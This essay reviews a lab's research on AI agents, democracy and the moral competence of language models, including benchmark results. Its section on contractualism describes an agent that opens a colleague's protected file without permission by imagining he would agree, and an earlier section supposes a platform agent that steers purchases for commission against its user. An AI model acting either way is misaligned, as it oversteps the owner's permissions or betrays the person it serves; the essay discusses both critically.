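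Lazar's demand for democratic authority is more convincing for a dominant platform than for a small forum. A critic could object that people choose their apps, whereas they rarely choose their state, but this objection is weaker when a platform is harder to leave. Someone can switch between similar chatbots in a minute, while a seller who leaves the site where all the customers shop may go out of business. It is also unclear which public should authorise a company that operates in a hundred countries. In a podcast interview with Imbue, an AI company, Lazar asked whether such decisions should belong to people in the user's own country, and added that those people would need proper authority too. That would rule out leaving the decision to whichever government is in power.

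### The Imbue workshop and its missing paper

Imbue convened a workshop with the lab on 30 September and 1 October 2024. According to Stone's *MINT-Imbue Workshop on LLMs and Society*, it assessed the likely effects of language model agents on society from the standpoint of classical liberalism, a tradition that puts individual freedom first and distrusts concentrated power. Stone describes the participants only as senior and early-career figures from industry, civil society and academia. The workshop was to lead to a working paper on how to design and develop agents that counter the concentration of technological power.

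No paper presented as the result of the workshop appears to be public. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) is the closest in subject. The lab lists it as a paper at ICML, a major machine learning conference. In the acknowledgements, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar thank members of the lab and Matt Boulos, among others, for comments on a draft. Boulos is Imbue's head of policy, according to Lawfare's *Matt Boulos*, but he is also an affiliate of the lab and could have read the draft for that reason. Neither the acknowledgements nor the lab's announcement, MINT Lab's *Accepted at ICML 2025*, mentions Imbue or the workshop. The workshop may well have influenced the paper, but nothing public shows that it did.

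### Agents for platforms and agents for users

Kapoor and colleagues begin by classifying today's big platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves and shape the dealings they handle. An intermediary may represent one side, as a lawyer does, or go between both, as a matchmaker does. It may serve its clients or itself, and it may just pass things along or decide what the two sides can do.

They then predict that agents will do most of what people now do online. A user might start with one agent for email and another for groceries, but would end up with a single digital concierge that had learned about them over years. Platform companies are likely to control the first successful agents, because they already have the users, the data and billions of dollars invested in AI, and can buy or undercut smaller rivals. Newer companies such as OpenAI may displace some of them, but they also want to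 become platforms. If these predictions are right, the typical agent will be what Kapoor and colleagues call a platform agent, which acts for the company that controls it. It would have more influence over its users than any website has today.

This could hurt shoppers, for example. Suppose a person asks an agent to buy headphones. One pair costs $100 and is worth $150 to the buyer, a gain of $50. Another costs $120 and is worth $140, a gain of $20. The first seller pays the platform a 5 per cent commission ($5), and the second pays 15 per cent ($18). An agent designed to maximise commission buys the second pair. The platform makes an extra $13, and the buyer is $30 worse off without knowing that the first pair existed.

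Shopping sites can already put such products at the top of their search results, but a buyer who keeps scrolling or looks elsewhere may find the better deal. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to check less as they come to rely on agents. They also expect manipulation to become more personal. Today's targeted advertising relies on statistical patterns and rarely changes what any one person does. An agent that has read the buyer's messages might know they are flying tomorrow and will not want to wait for a cheaper pair. Switching to another company's agent would mean starting again with one that knew nothing about the buyer.

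The alternative is an agent advocate, which the user controls and which acts only for them. It could run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud. In the example, it would buy the first pair. It could also search several shops, block attempts to track the buyer, and deal directly with an agent acting for the seller. Some service would still have to match buyers with sellers, but an advocate would be better than a busy person at noticing when that service was cheating.

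Kapoor and colleagues propose three kinds of help for advocates:

- **Models and computing power.** The public needs access to capable AI models that platforms do not own, because a company that supplies the model can forbid uses that cost it revenue. Governments could fund such models, and affordable computing power to run them.
- **Competition rules.** Regulators could stop shops and social networks from blocking users' agents, and could make it easy for people to take their data to another provider.
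- **Shared infrastructure.** Agents would carry credentials that show what they can do and who is accountable for them. Open protocols would let them communicate, and clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion.

The last of these draws on *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), in which Chan, Wei and colleagues, including Lazar, argue that changing how agents themselves behave will not be enough to make them safe and useful.

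One difficulty is who would pay for an advocate. A $5 advocate would save the headphone buyer $30, but the buyer never sees the $30 loss, and the platform's agent is free. A company that sells advocates would also be tempted to start taking commissions once it had enough users. Kapoor and colleagues concede that such companies may change direction, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. Easy switching between agents helps only users who can tell that their agent has stopped serving them.

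A more serious objection is that even a perfectly loyal agent may harm other people by serving its user. Lazar himself said in the Imbue interview that if people think only about alignment, agents will "just be aligned to the user's interest, and damn everybody else." For example, if 1,000 people send loyal advocates to buy 100 concert tickets, the people with the fastest advocates will get the tickets. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) study the disparities that could arise when some people have better agents than others, or have none. They think agents could widen existing divides or, under the right conditions, reduce them.

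Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal ability. This might protect someone negotiating a price, but it would not help with the tickets, where buyers compete without dealing with one another. A rule giving each person one entry in a lottery would work better, but somebody would have to impose it on everyone.

Kapoor and colleagues also call advocates a Pareto improvement on the default path, which would mean that some people gain and nobody loses. This claim is too strong, because platforms would lose revenue and, as Kapoor and colleagues accept, advocates might embolden criminals. But their case against platform agents doesn't depend on it. Inequality between users is a reason to make good advocates widely available, and giving platforms control of all the agents would not reduce it.

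Imbue has continued to press for similar policies. On 7 November 2025, Boulos reported in *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents* (2025) that Imbue, Anthropic, Intuit and four other companies had launched a group the week before to influence policy on agents. A month later, in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025), the company summarised Boulos's argument that the law on agents will determine whether people regain control of digital spaces or lose more freedom to platforms. Imbue makes tools for building and running agents, so it has a commercial as well as a political interest in open access.

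### Language models and democratic decisions

An AI agent that can shop for someone could perhaps also vote for them. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviewed experiments that used language models in democratic processes to summarise what the public had said, find or write statements that many people could support, predict how individuals would vote, and moderate discussions.

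In one experiment, *Generative Social Choice*, participants gave their opinions and GPT-4 wrote new statements that it predicted would attract more support than the existing ones. In a test on abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

Lazar and Manuali's main objection is that a policy chosen by a language model gives the losing side less reason to accept it than a majority vote does. Democracy has to let people with conflicting interests live together, so the losers need such a reason. Anyone can understand a majority vote and check the count, but nobody can inspect how a language model chose a policy, and running it again might give a different answer. The losers could also reasonably suspect that somebody had manipulated the model.

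They have a separate objection to models that stand in for voters. Even a model that predicted every vote correctly would take away the experience of taking part, which many philosophers consider valuable in itself. It would also rely on opinions people already hold, so a model trained on last year's survey would miss a change of mind in a voter who had since met someone harmed by a policy.

Summaries are less troubling in principle, since officials already struggle to read thousands of responses to a public consultation. But Boulos and colleagues at Imbue found in 2023 that models summarising public comments to a US government agency often changed their meaning in subtle but significant ways. Models also tend to miss rare but important points. If 990 people praise a new bus route and ten explain that wheelchair users cannot board, a summary that reports only strong support omits the access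 problem, which the council most needs to know about.

Lazar and Manuali therefore want to keep language models well away from formal decisions and use them in informal public debate. Models could help moderate discussions, reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism, translate for people who struggle with the national language, and answer questions about government services. A model that does one of these jobs badly can still do harm, but it does not decide anything on the public's behalf.

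The case for going further starts from the faults of existing democracy. Civil servants who summarise consultations are slow and have biases too. Politicians often represent their voters poorly, and few citizens have time to study every issue. An agent that acted on its user's views might give people more influence for less effort. Lazar and Manuali accept much of this and say the experiment with AI representatives is worth running. They also expect better summaries to become possible, but want AI held to a higher standard than human officials because one model's biases could affect far more decisions.

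A defender of the experiments can also separate drafting from deciding. In *Democratic Policy Development*, another project Lazar and Manuali discuss, a model helped to write proposals, but people then debated them and voted, so anyone who lost did so in an ordinary vote. Lazar and Manuali reply that politics does not lack proposals, and that people compromise more easily in a low-stakes experiment than in a real dispute. This is plausible, but they present it as a suspicion and do not test it. Their objection is much stronger against a model that makes the final decision than against one that suggests options for a vote.

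Lazar's own account of power implies that using AI in informal debate is risky too. A company whose model selects and summarises the news for millions of people can influence what they want before they vote. Lazar and Manuali's proposal would be safer if users controlled the model, as they are meant to with agent advocates.

### The Knight project and planning for future AI

Lazar brought these subjects together at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre at Columbia University that works on free speech, where he was senior AI adviser. The institute's *Call for Abstracts* scheduled a private workshop on draft papers for 18 and 19 November 2024 and a public symposium for 10 and 11 April 2025. Its event page, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms*, confirms the April dates. The lab's event list instead gives a combined workshop and symposium in November 2024 and a public symposium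 in October 2025. October is probably a mistake, especially as the MINT Lab dates the resulting collection of essays to May 2025.

The project aimed to study how advanced AI might threaten civil liberties and democratic institutions, and what could be done about it. Lazar and Katy Glenn Bass, the institute's research director, planned to choose 12 to 16 papers and pay $6,000 for each. The confirmed participants included the computer scientists Hoda Heidari and Arvind Narayanan; Alondra Nelson, Lazar's co-author on sociotechnical AI safety; and M. H. Tessler of Google DeepMind. Tessler had worked on using AI to help groups reach agreement, an approach that Lazar and Manuali criticise. One of the April panels was about whether AI can help people agree.

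Another participant, Tino Cuéllar, came from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which had held a workshop on democracy and AI with the lab in November 2023. He and Lazar later wrote an essay for the institute on how democracies can withstand the effects of AI agents.

The call asked for work that looks towards the horizon "without becoming obsessed with what lies beyond it." Two of the institute's essays differ on how to do that. In "Anticipatory AI Ethics", Lazar argues for studying the social effects of new AI capabilities before companies deploy them widely. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society greatly, but over decades, because organisations and laws adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They favour policies that make society more resilient across many possible futures,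 rather than drastic measures against a predicted superintelligence.

The two positions are fairly close, because slow adoption would give people more time for the work Lazar recommends. They differ over how much a new capability reveals about what will happen soon. The 2024 call left open the possibility that progress would stall. It had not stalled by late 2026, when agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress supports Lazar's advice to think about capabilities early, but it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction is about adoption. A hospital might take years to let an agent change prescriptions, even if the agent could already do it well.

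Kapoor expects slow change but still wants to act early, as his paper with Lazar on agent advocates shows. They want rules and open models in place before platforms lock in their advantage, and that lock-in could happen long before agents have transformed the economy.

In February 2026, the lab co-organised a workshop on "AGI-ready" institutions (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) alongside the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The workshop was about how to redesign democratic institutions so that they remain effective as AI advances. The lab's list gives no speakers or papers for it.

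## Seminars and workshops on the moral competence of language models

The lab co-organised a second workshop, on normative competence, at the same conference in February 2026. In the MINT Lab's usage, an agent has normative competence if it can recognise the reasons that bear on its actions and act on them. Moral competence is the part of normative competence that concerns moral reasons. A care robot has some moral competence if it notices that a patient is frightened, treats the fear as a reason to slow down, and slows down.

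The conference ran from 24 to 26 February at UNESCO House in Paris, according to *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26* (Werner, 2026). No programme or list of speakers for the workshop appears to be public. The lab reports that its manager, Daniel Kilov, gave several presentations at the conference and joined a panel. It also lists two of its papers there, one on testing moral competence and one on aligning AI through agreement.

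Lazar had been speaking about the subject since at least December 2024, when he gave four talks in ten days. According to the MINT Lab, he spoke at Lingnan University in Hong Kong on 5 December and criticised tests that cover only yes-or-no moral judgements. On 14 December he gave two keynotes at workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about evaluating the ethical competence of language models, and the other was about the philosophical foundations of pluralistic alignment, which means aligning AI with the values of people who disagree. OpenAI partly funded the research through a grant for "agentic evaluations" in 2024 and 2025, and the lab tested OpenAI's models along with others.

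### Why a right answer is not enough

The simplest test of moral competence measures how often a model's verdicts on moral cases match most people's. Suppose a user knows that a babysitter drinks while looking after the user's niece, and asks a model whether to tell the child's mother. Most people would say yes. The model also answers yes, so its answer is scored as correct. But its reason is that the mother would be angry if she later learned that the user had kept quiet. In a second case, the mother could never find out, so this reason no longer applies and the model advises the user to say nothing, even though the child is in just as much danger.

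A tester who ran both cases would catch the mistake from the verdicts alone. But nobody can write a variant for every bad reason a model might have, so it helps to examine the reasons directly. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares moral tests with mathematical ones. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat their errors, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers bigger.

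Asking for reasons does not fully solve the problem, because a model may give a good reason that had no influence on its verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

### What earlier tests left out

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. All but one elicited verdicts from the models, and 52 compared those verdicts with an answer presumed to be correct. Only 27 assessed the quality of the model's reasoning, and none checked whether the stated reasons had produced the verdict. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

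Snoswell and colleagues mainly object that researchers write cases that already point to what matters. A typical case leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, uses loaded words such as "steal", and ends with a request for a decision. They say this amounts to doing "99% of the work" for the model. They found only one paper in which models had to pick out the morally relevant facts from a raw stream of information, an ability they call moral sensitivity. That paper used text-based games.

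They also doubt that most moral questions have a correct answer to test against, because reasonable people disagree. Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, since majority views can contradict each other. For example, three people consider whether Tom must help a neighbour move house. Ann thinks he must, because he promised to and the promise binds him. Bob thinks Tom promised but that the promise isn't binding. Cara thinks such a promise would be binding but that Tom never made one. Most of them think he promised, and most think such a promise binds, yet most also think he has no duty to help, so a model trained to match every majority view would learn a contradiction.

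Snoswell and colleagues prefer to ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. They say no research has addressed the first requirement, although they earlier counted ten papers that check whether verdicts fall within acceptable bounds. Setting those bounds is easier than agreeing on one answer to every dilemma, but it still requires the tester to make a moral judgement.

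### Comparing models with people

Kilov and colleagues tested five abilities separately: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing what further information would help. They ran two experiments with six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3.

The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. The models and 22 members of the public answered questions about them, and another 590 people, none of them experts, compared pairs of answers. The second experiment used 12 new cases with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Professional philosophers also answered the questions, and 586 people assessed the answers.

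A statistical model turned the comparisons into scores, with the public's score set at zero. If a system scores b, the model's estimated probability that assessors prefer its answer to the public's is 1/(1 + e^(−b)). GPT-4o's best score, 0.33, gives a probability of about 58 per cent, and Claude's lowest, −0.35, gives about 41 per cent. The table gives the statistically significant differences that Kilov and colleagues report.

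| Ability | Published cases: better than the public | New cases: different from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting relevant features | GPT-4o (0.33), o1 (0.24), DeepSeek (0.17), Claude (0.14) | Worse: Claude (−0.35), Gemini (−0.21), DeepSeek (−0.14) |
| Weighing them | GPT-4o (0.28), o1 (0.25), Claude (0.18) | Worse: Claude (−0.34), Gemini (−0.17) |
| Explaining why they matter | GPT-4o (0.18) | None |
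| Reaching a clear judgement | Llama (0.20) | None |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek (0.22), Llama (0.20), GPT-4o (0.17), Gemini (0.16) | Better: Gemini |

No model did significantly worse than the public on the published cases, but half the models did worse at identifying what was morally relevant in the new cases. Kilov and colleagues concluded that standard tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning.

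The results support that warning, but they don't show what caused the drop, because the new cases differed from the published ones in several ways. They were noisier, but they were also unfamiliar to the models, which may have done well on the published cases partly because those cases were in their training data. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also helped rewrite the new cases.

For each case, the researchers picked the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer. "Worse than the public" therefore means worse than a good answer from the public, which makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less damning.

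The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five abilities. Perhaps moral philosophy doesn't make people better at everyday dilemmas. Or perhaps assessors with no training in it did not recognise the better answers, in which case their ratings of the models are also less reliable.

### Results for newer models

Lazar spoke on the subject again at ANU on 11 June 2026. Pearson wrote in the notice that Lazar would explain the motivation for a series of lab experiments on understanding and improving models' moral reasoning and, "if there's time", present the results. Two papers from that summer probably report some of these results, and both reach more optimistic conclusions than the 2025 study.

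Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a test in which experts write a checklist for each dilemma and an AI judge marks a model's answer against it. Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MoReBench*, had found that success in maths, coding and science does not predict success on the test. Zhu and Lazar thought the test was unfair because the experts wrote checklists while the models wrote essays, and a good essay need not mention everything. When asked to write checklists too, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the experts had listed. Their essays had scored 68 to 72 per cent.

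They also argued that many of the experts' criteria were too specific or combined several requirements. Rewriting 44 per cent of the criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. But more general criteria are usually easier to meet, and GPT-5.4, which did the rewriting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which checked it, were both among the models whose scores rose.

The results for small models also call for caution. Llama 3.1 8B covered 86 per cent of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge. If so, listing relevant considerations is too easy a task to separate good moral reasoners from poor ones. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could do well at this task and still fail in messier situations.

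The second paper, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), dealt with those messier situations. It tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, on 1,000 cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then listed them again after the researchers added an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. A morally sensitive model should give much the same list both times.

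The researchers measured how similar the two lists were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the models were still responding to the original case. The noise often changed how many features they listed, but apparently not the main content.

This method doesn't need a human or AI judge to decide which features matter, so it is easy to repeat. But it can't detect a mistake that a model makes in both the clean and noisy cases. A model that overlooked a patient's lack of consent in both would look stable. Kilov and colleagues relied on earlier studies for evidence that models do well on clean cases. They also did not compare the models with people, so it is unclear whether newer models would match the public at spotting what matters in the 2025 cases.

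The lab's published assessments do not all agree. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an undated review that does not cover the two 2026 papers, concludes that models have learned what moral conclusions sound like without the processes that lead people to them. The newer results weaken the review's claim that models cannot reliably tell what matters in a noisy case. They have less bearing on whether models act on what they know, because all of these experiments tested written answers.

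The lab's current research plan calls this the gap between "knowing" and "doing". The lab says its projects cover military targeting and insurance claims, and that it may put agents into simulations where they have to cooperate with each other. An agent handling claims, for instance, would have to notice without prompting that a customer's paperwork was late because of a death in the family.

### Deciding by imagined agreement

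An agent that recognises the relevant reasons still has to decide what to do when people's interests conflict. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Lazar and Kilov, draws on contractualism, which holds, roughly, that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Nobody can negotiate before every decision, so the paper proposes that AI systems approximate what a negotiation would produce. A system could follow a rule that people have already accepted, which is quick, or simulate a negotiation, which takes longer but works better in unusual cases. It should put in more effort when the case is unusual and the stakes are high.

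They measure the benefit of an arrangement by multiplying together what each person gains from it. The system should choose the method with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the cost of using it:

expected value of (gain₁ × gain₂ × … × gainₙ) − cost of the method

One of their test cases involves a research collaborator's protected file. In a version with invented numbers, Ana and Ben are applying for a grant that is due tonight. Ana's AI agent needs a table from Ben's protected file, but Ben is on a plane.

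With little effort, the agent applies the rule against opening other people's protected files without permission, so it leaves the file alone and they miss the deadline. With more effort, it considers what Ben would say if asked. Ben wants the grant too, so he would probably let the agent copy one table and leave a note explaining why. If Ana gains 8 and Ben gains 5, the benefit is 8 × 5 = 40. If we subtract 1 for the effort of following the rule and 5 for the effort of simulating the negotiation, the rule yields 0 − 1 = −1 and the negotiation yields 40 − 5 = 35, so the extra thought is worthwhile.

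Now suppose Ana only wants to save ten minutes and the file contains Ben's private notes. Ben would refuse, so both methods lead the agent to leave the file alone. The rule yields −1 and the negotiation −5, so the agent should follow the rule. It can't know these totals in advance, so it has to judge from how unusual the request is and how much depends on it.

Levine and colleagues tried this with the models DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. Half of the 240 main test cases were easy, with the rule giving the right answer, and half were hard, with everyone benefiting if the rule was broken. Models that followed rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models that always simulated a negotiation were almost perfect but used the most computation. Models that chose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and computation.

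The near-perfect score is weak evidence that the method is morally right. The researchers defined the correct answer as the one that benefited everyone, then told the models in the negotiation group to look for that answer and to ignore other ideas about rights. But the experiment shows that models can follow the method and save effort on easy cases.

Simulated consent also carries a risk that following the rule avoids, because the agent may misjudge Ben and open a confidential file against his wishes. The instructions told models to assume that their decision would set no precedent, which is unrealistic for an agent with thousands of users. People would have less reason to protect their files if every agent could open them after imagining that the owner would agree. Levine and colleagues describe another method that would address this problem by asking what would happen if everyone acted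 the same way.

### When people disagree about morality itself

Kilov and Nick Schuster, an affiliate of the lab, published *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* in 2025. According to the lab's summary, they argue that persistent moral disagreement calls into question whether anyone can justify the values they give an AI system and whether aligning it is feasible.

Contractualists have a good answer to part of the second problem. People don't need to share values to reach an agreement that benefits them all. A vegetarian and a meat-eater planning an office lunch can agree to order both vegetarian and meat dishes, and an AI system could suggest this without deciding who is right about meat. Levine and colleagues also propose taking rules from democratic processes, which would give the system a starting point it had not invented.

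The answer is weaker when people disagree about the terms of the negotiation. If the vegetarian thinks animals' interests count, a deal between two people leaves out the animals, who have the most to lose. An AI system that simulates the negotiation has to decide whether to include them, and it takes a side either way. Some people also think certain things, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment, should not be open to bargaining at all.

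The formula has a similar difficulty. Doubling the scale on which Ana's gains are measured doubles every product, so the best arrangement stays the same. But the weight given to the method's computing does not double, so a different method may now score best. Someone has to decide how much each person's gain counts relative to computing, and people may disagree about that as well.

Contractualists can reply that any method needs some starting assumptions, and that theirs at least require a system to consider everyone it recognises as affected. That is a reason to prefer their approach to imposing one group's values, but it does not justify the assumptions to someone who rejects them, so the first of Kilov and Schuster's problems remains. Levine and colleagues allow for such disagreement, saying that their way of saving effort could also serve people who prefer a different moral ideal.

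### Moral agency and delegation

At the lab's November seminar, Jen Semler objected to delegating certain moral decisions to an AI system because it is not a moral agent, however reliable its judgements. Semler also argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) that a moral agent need not be conscious.

The second claim, about what a moral agent has to be, removes a common reason for thinking that a machine could never be one. It is compatible with the first, which is about what people should do with systems that are not moral agents. A hospital could accept that an unconscious machine might one day qualify as a moral agent and still refuse to let today's software decide which patient gets the last intensive care bed.

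Together, the claims imply that the objection to delegation depends on what AI systems are like. This objection would no longer apply to a future system that became a moral agent, whether or not it was conscious. Someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness would expect the objection to last much longer.

The lab's tests can't yet show when a system has reached that point. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a strong sense of moral competence that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and a list of relevant features is not evidence of any of these. Under Semler's own distinction between simple and complex moral agents, a machine could also be a source of moral action without being responsible for it. If it gave the bed to the wrong patient, the family would still need a person or an institution to hold to account.
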